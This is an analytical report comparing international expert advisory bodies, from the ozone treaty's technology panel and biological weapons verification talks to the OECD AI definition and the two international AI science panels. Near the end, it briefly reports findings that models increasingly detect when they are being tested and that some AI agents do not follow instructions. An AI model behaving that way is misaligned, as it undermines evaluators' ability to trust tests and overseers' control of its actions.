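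According to UNEP's *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates and members, TEAP should have about 18 to 22 members. It has five committees of about 20 people each, covering foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and the pesticide methyl bromide. Members are volunteers, and about half should come from developing countries. When the parties ask a question that no committee covers, TEAP can appoint a temporary task force, which normally lasts no more than a year. The ozone treaty therefore uses fixed mandates inside a standing body, which can continue the work after a task force disbands.

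Many of these experts come from industry. A refrigeration engineer knows whether a new fluid will catch fire or ruin a compressor, which an atmospheric chemist probably does not. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that climate policy should copy the ozone treaty by enlisting industry expertise and setting manageable goals. It says the IPCC assessed ways of cutting emissions with the methods it used for atmospheric science, and produced results that were "broad, vague, and disconnected from practical problems". The comparison is a bit unfair, because the IPCC has to cover the whole economy, while an ozone committee can look at one use of one chemical.

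The parties to the Montreal Protocol also asked good questions that an engineer could answer. According to a UNEP record of the follow-up, at their June 1990 meeting in London they asked the technology and economic panels for the earliest technically feasible dates for further cuts, and for the costs. The original treaty had only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. The London meeting set a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later the parties brought it forward to 1996.

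The panels deserve some of the credit for this, but alarming new measurements of ozone loss also pushed governments to act. It helped that a few companies made most CFCs and that some of them expected to sell the replacements. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, a chapter from an IPCC report, cites several evaluations that found the phase-out went faster and cost less than negotiators had expected.

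### From a finding to a decision

Methyl bromide is a detailed example of how the advice works. Farmers used it to kill soil pests before planting. To get a "critical use" exemption after the phase-out, a country had to show that losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption. It also had to show that no technically and economically feasible alternative was available to the user, acceptable for health and the environment, and suited to the crop and local conditions.

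The second condition sets a stricter test than whether a substitute exists. A treatment that works in a laboratory does not count if farmers cannot buy it or if it fails in their soil.

Applications are due on 24 January. The methyl bromide committee publishes its first recommendations in about May, the parties discuss them mid-year, and the applicant can respond. The committee then issues final recommendations for the annual meeting of the parties, which normally authorises the exemptions it agrees on. The process takes less than a year. A similar procedure covers "essential uses" of other chemicals, which the applicant must show are necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society.

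TEAP does not recommend policy, and governments make the final decisions, but its findings often lead directly to those decisions. Few expert bodies have a better record of getting their advice adopted. The parties have revised the list of permitted industrial uses several times in light of TEAP's advice. They also repeatedly extended an exemption for laboratory work that was originally granted for two years, and made it indefinite in 2019.

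The admiring *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) credits advice that went to countries "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". The treaty's voting rules must help too. If the parties cannot reach consensus on tightening an existing control, a two-thirds majority can tighten it, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. A state that dislikes the evidence therefore has less to gain from blocking consensus.

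TEAP has also been badly wrong. In 1998 it projected that the use of HCFCs, a less damaging replacement for CFCs, would reach 163,000 tonnes by 2015. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* reports that TEAP's later estimates put the figure above 700,000 tonnes, because use in developing countries was growing quickly. In 2007 the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner. TEAP could correct its own mistake because it had not disbanded after its 1998 report.

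### Members with a stake in the answer

Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer, according to his declaration in UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. He also declares that AGC makes HCFCs and HFCs, both of which the treaty restricts, and several other fluorinated chemicals. Such a company knows a great deal about how hard an old chemical is to replace and whether a new one is ready, but it could also profit if a committee exaggerated the difficulty or declared the new chemical ready too early.

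The treaty's parties chose to manage such conflicts rather than ban them. Under rules they adopted in 2012, members must declare their interests and those of their partners and dependants every year, including jobs, shares, patents and research funding. They must report any significant change within 30 days. A member may withhold information to protect a trade secret or national security, but must then stay out of all discussions on the subject.

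A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, because TEAP is supposed to contain people who disagree. The possibility of a future job does not count either, unless an application is pending. If discussion cannot resolve a conflict, three-quarters of the other members can exclude a colleague from a piece of work, and two-thirds of the panel can dismiss a member.

A three-quarters majority is hard to reach, especially when the people voting may have industry ties of their own. The mix of members is probably better protection. A producer that exaggerates has to convince competitors, customers and government specialists who know the subject as well as it does. This would work less well where a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and share an interest in the answer.

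### Scientists who advise on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 members. They serve as individuals, alongside their normal jobs, and advise the organisation's director-general. For more specialised subjects, the board uses temporary working groups that bring in outside experts.

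Earlier working groups covered subjects such as verification, toxins from living organisms, and the overlap between chemistry and biology. *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) says a group on education and outreach led to a permanent advisory board on that subject, an unusually clear result for a temporary group. It also says the Scientific Advisory Board's advice informed the analytical methods of the laboratories the OPCW relies on.

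The newest group dealt with AI. It grew out of a conference in Rabat in October 2024, and its mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). It had 15 experts, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. The group met informally in January and held its first official meeting in April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). It held two more official meetings, one in Shanghai in June and one in September with outside speakers. Each official meeting lasted three days.

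According to an OPCW presentation (2026), the group had to judge what AI makes newly possible, how the OPCW could use it, how to govern that use, and what signs might reveal misuse. Four subgroups split the work. One covered the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals, where AI could help a legitimate chemist or a weapon maker. The others covered data reliability and protection, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training.

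The final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March and supports its recommendations with about 120 pages of detailed findings. The group finished it within 15 months and with only nine days of official meetings, fewer than any of the cyber GGEs had. Its task was easier in one important way, because it had to advise, not negotiate.

Experts do not control what happens to their advice. *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024) stresses that the OPCW and its member states decide whether any of the board's advice goes forward, and warns that others may take it out of context. Nine months is too short to judge the uptake of the AI report.

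Independent scientists also lack access to secrets. In 2013 the board truthfully reported that it had too little information to comment on whether a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks existed, but some governments could have given a much better answer. Attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and states added the group to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals in 2019. After the attack, German media reported that Germany's intelligence service had obtained a sample in the 1990s.

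### Fifty organisations shut out

The UN cyber groups consist of government delegates, so technical knowledge from outside government has to come from observers and invited speakers. When the new permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, opened applications in April 2026, 92 organisations applied to attend its plenaries. States blocked 50 of them. Russia objected to 43, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar both belong to organisations that were blocked.

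Some of the published figures differ. The *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives 43 objections among 70 applicants, which means states turned away more than half of them. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which more than 30 organisations and experts signed, calls the number of objections unprecedented.

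The rules make it easy for a state to keep an organisation out. UNODA explains that an organisation is admitted only if no state objects, and that states need not give a reason for objecting. After an objection, the chair has up to three months for informal consultations. She approached the eight states that had objected, and all of them maintained their objections. Those eight states make up 4 per cent of the UN's membership, and one of them was responsible for most of the exclusions. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which every member is equally likely to block.

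Russia argues in its defence that every state agreed to these rules in 2025, including the right to object. The rules also require outside organisations to stay technical and apolitical. Russia says the organisations it rejected make unfounded political accusations about who is behind cyberattacks, or spread propaganda against particular countries. Nicaragua argued that organisations which campaign against certain states will struggle to be impartial, and Cuba asked for balance. China supports outside organisations taking part in principle but says they have to follow the agreed procedure.

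Parts of this case are sound. Governments do have the right to object, and Western ones use it too. The EU blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, over its links to Russia's security service and EU sanctions on its parent group. The concern about balance also has some basis, since EU Cyber Direct itself expects most outside expertise to come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America unless somebody intervenes.

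The case for access rests on expertise. Private companies own and run much of the internet, and their staff deal with attacks as they happen. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that rich governments can call in their own companies, while poorer ones depend on international meetings to hear from these experts. At the July session, Kiribati said that technical partners had helped shape its national strategy and laws, and that small states feel every exclusion more than others do. New Zealand, a rich country, said it also lacked ready access to such expertise.

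Russia's argument fails mainly because it made so many objections without giving specific reasons. Under the rules that allow objections, states should use them "judiciously". The EU published its reasons for its one objection, so anyone can check them, while Russia gave one general reason for all 43. Poland complained that one of the rejected bodies was a university centre in Łódź that studies international law. Russia's ban on "political attribution" could also exclude many of those who know most about state hacking, because working out who carried out an attack is a large part of what security researchers do.

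The practical damage is less certain. Blocked organisations can still send written contributions and hold side events. Canada, Britain and others say that these organisations can also attend the two thematic groups, because those meetings are informal. China and Iran want the plenary's rules to apply there too. China fears that the groups will otherwise become little more than workshops, whose results nobody takes seriously. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists a pool of experts among the chair's preparations for the groups. Iran wants that pool limited to people from accredited organisations.

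A group can meet in private and still do good work. The GGE that wrote the 11 cyber norms met in private, and TEAP admits no observers, though anyone can ask to present information to it. TEAP can work this way because the engineers it needs are already members. The cyber forum has no engineers as members, so excluding outsiders does it more harm.

People can be excluded from a group's work even when no one objects to their taking part. TEAP works only in English. At the cyber forum, delegations asked for interpretation and for timetables that would let them follow both thematic groups. EU Cyber Direct argues that a delegation that lacks the language skills or staff to take part is excluded in practice, even though it has a seat.

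### Knowledge, independence and commitment

No membership rule gives a group everything it needs. People who know a technology well often work for companies that profit from it. Scientists without such ties are easier to trust, but they may not see what companies and intelligence services keep secret. Government delegates can commit their countries to a text, which is valuable, but they first remove whatever their countries dislike.

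The ozone treaty avoids much of this problem by having engineers assess whether a substitute works and governments decide what to do about it. Because the governments ask the questions and adopt the decisions, they have a stake in the advice even though they did not write it. Letting delegates edit the engineers' findings would probably not have made the governments more committed.

That division of labour depends on governments already agreeing about the goal. The parties to the ozone treaty wanted to get rid of certain chemicals, and most of the remaining problems were technical. The members of the cyber groups have never agreed on whether they want new binding rules. An independent panel could still have helped them with some facts, such as how reliably investigators can trace an attack to a government. That matters a great deal for any right to retaliate, but the panel could not have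 told them whether such a right should exist. And since Russia rejected 43 organisations partly because of how they attribute attacks, agreeing on the panel's members might have been as hard as agreeing on the law.

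## Which kinds of output get used?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In the early 1990s its members tried to separate technical questions from political ones, much as the ozone treaty does. They first asked a group of experts which methods of checking compliance might work, and then asked another group to turn the answer into a treaty. The experts finished early and their list of methods led to negotiations, but after more than six years the negotiators had not produced a treaty that members could sign.

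This contrast might suggest that expert groups should keep to narrow, non-binding work. The groups below produced different kinds of output, so comparing them is one way to test that.

| Group | Output | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons verification experts, 1992–1993 | List of technical options | Led to treaty negotiations |
| Biological weapons Ad Hoc Group, 1995–2001 | Treaty text | No agreement |
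| Biological weapons working group, created 2022 | Recommendations, mainly for new bodies | Last session due 7–11 December 2026 |
| OECD expert group on AI, 2018–2019 | Draft principles and a definition | Ministers adopted them; legislators copied the definition |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024 | Proposals for new institutions | The UN created two in August 2025 |
| WHO genome editing committee, 2018–2021 | Standards for research and oversight | Few national laws clearly follow from it |

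### Twenty-one ways to check

The verification experts, known as VEREX, got a technical task because governments could not agree on a political one. Ward (2004) recounts in *The BWC Protocol* that in 1991 the United States blocked proposals to negotiate on verification, arguing that no international system could verify compliance. It agreed only to a study of what was feasible.

Any member of the convention could join the study. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the group, which held four two-week sessions between March 1992 and September 1993. VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures. Some work from a distance, such as satellite images, surveys of scientific publications and government declarations. Others require a visit, during which inspectors might interview staff, take samples or audit records.

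At the first session, delegations could add any measure to the list, and the group did not judge whether it was useful. A rapporteur then described each measure, and the group evaluated it against criteria in the mandate, including its cost, its effect on legitimate research, the risk to trade secrets and whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work. The last criterion is especially hard to meet in biology, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

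The experts agreed that no single measure could settle whether a country was complying. They examined five combinations of measures, one of which joined declarations and shared information with satellite images and visual inspection. Some combinations worked better than the individual measures, but others could make the measures' weaknesses worse. The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. The risk to such secrets was one of the main objections to inspections.

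The group finished three months before its preferred deadline. It concluded by consensus that "some" of the measures would strengthen the convention, but did not specify which ones. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive". That is a fair description of the conclusions, but less so of the hundreds of pages of evaluations behind them.

The UN General Assembly commended the report to all the convention's members. The expert group's mandate allowed a majority of them to call a conference on the report, so no single government could keep it from being discussed. The conference met in September 1994 and, according to the Arms Control Association, accepted that measures were available to strengthen the convention. It created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate, with a mandate to draw on the VEREX measures "as appropriate" (text in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

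VEREX therefore produced a study with new findings, and governments used it. But it was also lucky that Bill Clinton won the American presidency while the experts were at work, because his administration thought that a treaty could deter cheating even if compliance could not be fully verified. Ward describes VEREX as a "convenient placeholder" for governments that were waiting for American policy to change. He is probably right, but when the policy changed, these governments had a technical study ready to use.

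### The protocol that failed

The Ad Hoc Group had to write a protocol, a legally binding additional treaty. Its mandate covered measures to check compliance, voluntary exchanges of information, definitions of key terms, and Article X of the convention, which promises countries access to biological technology for peaceful purposes. Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until early 2001, argues that this mix doomed the talks from the start.

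Russia had insisted on including definitions. Its proposals included threshold quantities of dangerous agents, below which a facility would count as complying. Ward objects that this would have created safe havens for weapons work, since a few kilograms can sicken or kill thousands of people. Developing countries had insisted on Article X. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted a country refused an export licence to be able to appeal to a panel of experts, whose ruling would be binding. To defend a refusal, the exporting country might have had to reveal secret intelligence about the buyer.

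About 50 governments regularly took part in the talks, according to *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001). By 2001 their draft ran to 343 pages, with brackets around much of the disputed text. Tóth, who chaired this group too, replaced it in March with a 218-page compromise text (both page counts are from USINFO, 2001). Chairs had ended the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear tests in much the same way.

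The BWC protocol talks collapsed after the United States rejected the text. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that on 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support the text "even with changes". He argued that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site, while their visits could expose American trade secrets and biodefence work. Some delegations wanted to go on without the United States, but NTI records that Tóth saw little point in a protocol that left out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

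Delegates spent the rest of the session on a procedural report about their own work. They could not agree on that either, because they were divided over whether to blame the United States, even indirectly. In December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the chair suspended the convention's review conference to prevent it from failing outright. When members met again in November 2002, they settled for three weeks of meetings a year from 2003 to 2005 (Sims, 2003, *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*).

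It is still disputed whether the protocol would have survived if the United States had not rejected it. Ward thinks it would not have. In May 2001 China, Pakistan, Iran and others had asked to go back to the bracketed draft, and Iran had said there would be no protocol unless the export question was resolved. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, reply that shortly before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the chair's text as the basis for a final deal. These statements came after the May request, so the talks were probably going better than Ward allows. But a state can accept a text as a basis and still hold out for changes, and under the consensus rule one such state would have been enough to block the protocol.

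The two groups had the same chair, open membership and consensus rule, but very different tasks. VEREX could record that inspections had both strengths and weaknesses, which every delegation could accept. The other group had to draft a protocol specifying which sites inspectors could enter, who could send them and when a government could refuse. VEREX also never had to deal with export controls, which might have wrecked even a non-binding agreement.

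### A new attempt after two decades

The convention's members returned to verification in December 2022, when a review conference created a working group to report to the next one, in 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and help for countries under attack. It also notes that the new group does not affect the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group. Sims had expected that mandate to run out in 2001, but Ward maintained that it still existed legally, and the 2022 conference avoided settling the question.

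The working group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026. By the end of the previous session, in August, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. Delegates had made only "modest progress" at the February session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

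The percentage makes agreement look closer than it is. All agreed text is provisional until states accept the whole document. On the first day in August, delegations refused to confirm several passages they had already accepted in informal talks. They also had to work out that "biannually" in an earlier English text meant every two years, not twice a year. The remaining disputes include economic sanctions, export restrictions and whether the new bodies should decide by consensus. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, but in August the United States also held up several passages.

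The draft would mainly create institutions. One new body would review science and technology, using experts who serve in a personal capacity, report every year and can set up temporary groups on particular subjects. Another would organise help for developing countries. Even if delegates adopt the draft after four years and 60 working days, it would leave verification, the question VEREX studied, to yet another open-ended working group. Delegates have not agreed whether that group may discuss legally binding arrangements.

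That would still be a real gain for a treaty with so few institutions of its own. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that the whole process risked "imploding" if they failed to agree.

### A definition that legislators could copy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, moved much faster on AI. Its group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of governments turned the group's work into a draft in March, and ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles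 drawn from it.

The recommendation has five principles for AI, such as transparency and accountability, and five pieces of advice for governments, such as investing in research. Few governments would have objected to any of them. The more useful part was the definition of an "AI system", a subject the expert group had worked on in its paper for the OECD. Anyone who writes a law on AI has to define what it covers without including ordinary software or making it easy for companies to design products that fall outside the definition.

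The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, traces this wording into a 2020 US federal law. Executive orders under both the Biden and Trump administrations then used that law's definition.

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The new version allows for implicit objectives and adds "content" to the list of possible outputs, making clear that chatbots and image generators count. The European Union then used nearly the same words in its AI Act. The Act's *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage, says the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also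 adopted the revised definition, and Colorado drew on it for a state law.

The American law of 2020 kept the old wording, and one contributor to the handbook calls the absence of the word "generate" its most notable flaw. When legislators copy a definition into a law, later changes to the source don't reach the law unless someone amends it. The OECD could at least update the original, because a committee remained responsible for it after the expert group had finished. If a group with a fixed mandate doesn't report to a particular body, nobody is responsible for updating its work after it finishes.

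The effect of the principles themselves is harder to judge. Forty-seven jurisdictions have endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. In a review of its own work, the OECD (2024) found that 41 of the 46 countries that had signed up had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017. Many of them would surely have written one anyway, given how much interest in AI grew in those years. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye did report building on the principles, but some governments told the OECD that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures.

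### Two institutions out of seven proposals

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI mostly proposed new institutions. It had 39 members, who started work in October 2023 and published their final report in September 2024. Its seven proposals were:

- an international scientific panel;
- a regular policy dialogue between governments;
- an exchange for technical standards;
- a network to train officials and researchers;
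- a global fund to help poorer countries use AI;
- a framework for governing data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in a single resolution in August 2025. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel a "direct product" of the body's recommendation. This is true, but France and Canada had already announced plans for an international panel on AI in 2018. Those plans led to a partnership for research and pilot projects.

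Timing also helped. World leaders endorsed both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, only days after the advisory body's final report came out in September. They could act that quickly because negotiators had been discussing a panel and a dialogue since the spring, after the body's interim report. The final report came too late to add much to that part of the compact.

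The resolution created none of the other five, though governments and UN officials did not drop them all. Standards organisations set up a shared database, and the UN turned the office of its technology envoy into a permanent office for digital technologies. Support for the fund has been the hardest to win. In the compact, governments asked only for options for voluntary financing, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still appealing for $3 billion to start it.

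The UN accepted a panel of part-time experts and a yearly dialogue, while the proposal that needed large sums of money stalled. The advisory body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but governments reduced this to once. The body had also decided not to recommend an international agency for AI, at least for now. Its success rate would look worse if it had recommended everything its members discussed.

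### Standards for editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Such changes can pass to later generations. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded within weeks by setting up a committee of 18 experts to propose standards for research and oversight.

The committee gave its most important advice at its first meeting, in March 2019, when it said it would be irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with clinical use of this kind of editing for the time being. In its final reports, published in July 2021, it recommended an international registry of trials, a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research, and checks on scientists who move their work to countries with weaker rules. It also gave governments a framework for reviewing their own laws, but did not call for a treaty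 or a permanent ban.

WHO began setting up the registry in 2019, so this recommendation was partly in place before the committee finished. The committee had much less influence on national laws. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries already prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and that none expressly allowed them. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime from March 2021, four months before the final reports. The Chinese scandal, which also led to the committee's creation, is a more likely cause of that law than the committee's work.

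The best evidence of an effect on conduct comes from Russia. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for couples who would otherwise have deaf children. The Russian health ministry reportedly called this premature and backed WHO's position. The ministry might have done the same without the committee, but it had an international position to cite while the work was still only a plan.

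Governments have since moved in different directions. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for work on heritable editing, although lawyers disagree about whether national law permits it. By late 2025, American start-ups were openly raising money for research on editing embryos. A registry can make such work more visible, but scientists who want to hide an experiment will not register it.

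### Cheap advice and binding rules

In much of this record, whether governments use an output seems to depend more on how much they would have to do or give up than on whether it is legally binding. VEREX did not commit anyone to accept an inspector, and the OECD left each government to decide what accountability meant. But some non-binding outputs require considerable work. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have a voluntary exchange of information about their biological activities, which takes officials time to prepare. SIPRI found that by 1993 only 12 of the more than 130 members had taken part in all seven rounds, and 58 had taken part at least once. The ban on blinding lasers is binding, but it required little of armies that hardly used them.

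Conduct follows a different pattern, with the clearest changes coming where a binding rule took up the experts' work. For example, governments turned the ozone engineers' advice into binding phase-outs. The OECD's definition helps determine which products fall under the EU's AI Act, and therefore which companies have legal duties. The OECD's experts deserve only a small share of the credit, because European legislators wrote the duties and could have found another definition.

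Voluntary outputs have a weaker record on their own. Every UN member endorsed the eleven cyber norms, but the norms have not visibly restrained the states that hack most. Even when governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, their approval does not oblige them to cut emissions.

Legal force may not have made the difference, because governments tend to pass binding rules when they are already willing to act, and some of them would have acted without the rule. Even if it did, expert groups should not necessarily write treaties themselves, since the Ad Hoc Group spent years on one and left nothing in force. They can instead produce something specific that a legislator or treaty body can adopt, such as a definition, a threshold or a test with clear criteria. For example, a parliament could copy the autonomous weapons group's agreed description of those weapons into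 national law without waiting for Russia or the United States to accept a treaty.

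## What have the international AI panels produced?

The two main international panels on AI write assessments of existing research, and neither may recommend policies. Their assessments differ from the OECD's definition of an AI system, which lawmakers could copy because it was a finished piece of text. One panel, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

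### A report that began at a summit

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to develop an independent report on what such systems can do and what could go wrong. Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* scheduled a first version for the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one for the fourth. The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The full report followed on 29 January 2025, four weeks late but ahead of the next summit, in Paris. It summarised the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, and on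 techniques for reducing those risks.

By October 2025 the report's leaders had decided that one report a year was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They published the first of their shorter "Key Updates" that month and a second in November.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. They found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Pre-release tests had become less trustworthy, because models more often detected when they were being tested. Several companies had added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

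The second report also covers less ground than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. The scope was narrowed partly to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel.

### Who controls the text

More than 30 people write the Safety Report, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and a panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations. The companies that reviewed the 2026 report included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

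The writers consider all these comments but decide for themselves what to change. The British procedures give the chair, Bengio, final decision-making authority and "ultimate responsibility" for the report, while its disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent his views. This suits an assessment because Bengio is responsible for whether the report summarises the research fairly, and he may disagree with some of that research. The procedures also ask contributors to seek consensus and allow the report to note dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

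No government can therefore block a sentence the way it could in the IPCC. But a government can more easily disown a sentence it has not approved. The government advisers are supposed to promote the findings at home, a much weaker commitment than line-by-line approval.

The United States belonged to the original group of 30 nations but is not among the 29 that nominated advisers for the 2026 report. If the report had required consensus, American opposition could have prevented its publication. It was published with many writers from American universities, but without the backing of the government of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

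Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. In 2025 the British government said it would keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home for the report. The report has no end date, but it could still be at risk if the British government changed its mind.

### Forty members and a vote

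The UN panel has a firmer legal basis in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution allows at most two of the panel's 40 members to share an affiliation and bars UN employees from serving. The panel may publish shorter briefs on particular subjects in addition to its annual report.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names.

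The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov.

Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The point about authority is weak, because the panel is not even allowed to recommend policy. The complaint about selection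 is more reasonable. Guterres's office published its criteria, but governments had to judge a list of 40 people chosen from a very large pool. Two of the 40 are American professors, so American researchers are represented even though their government opposes the panel.

The General Assembly could appoint the panel despite the American objection because it can decide by majority. In the IPCC or the cyber working groups, an objection on this scale would probably have stopped the decision.

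The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons. The panel also treats military misuse of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate. This boundary will be hard to maintain, because a model that finds flaws in software can be useful to both a bank and an army.

### Does the UN panel expire?

The resolution sets a time limit only for the panel's members, whom the Assembly selects "for a term of three years". The current terms run from February 2026 to February 2029. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

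The paragraph is better read as letting the panel continue after its members' terms expire. The United Nations calls the panel a "standing" mechanism, and the paragraph does not require a decision or set an expiry date, although the word "continuation" could suggest that the terms of reference lapse unless the Assembly renews them.

Its future is less secure than this suggests. The resolution does not cover what happens after the first terms end, so the panel will have no members from February 2029 unless the Assembly appoints some. The panel also has no budget of its own. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invites voluntary donations. The panel's first report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whom the panel could not have done its work. The IPCC, which also has no end date, came close to running out of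 money in 2026.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Who writes | Chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
| Who settles the text | Writers, under a chair with the final say | Members, by "broad consensus" |
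| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Secretariat | British government institute and Mila | United Nations |
| End date | None | None, but the Assembly may review the panel from September 2027 |

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members.

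The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already do not.

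Much of the report concerns people who use AI but have no influence over how companies build it. For example, in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a statement to patients about what they had received intravenously. The panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes uses unless developers have adapted and tested it for the language and setting.

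The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that these rarely include any measure of their own effects. They also described a UN platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This is close to a recommendation, and it would favour the UN, which hosts the panel.

The panel was candid about what it does not know. It could not say:

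- whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy;
- how AI will change the number and quality of jobs;
- how much AI increases the danger of someone deliberately starting a pandemic;
- how well the existing governance instruments work in practice.

It also found no standard way of measuring AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its whole life cycle.

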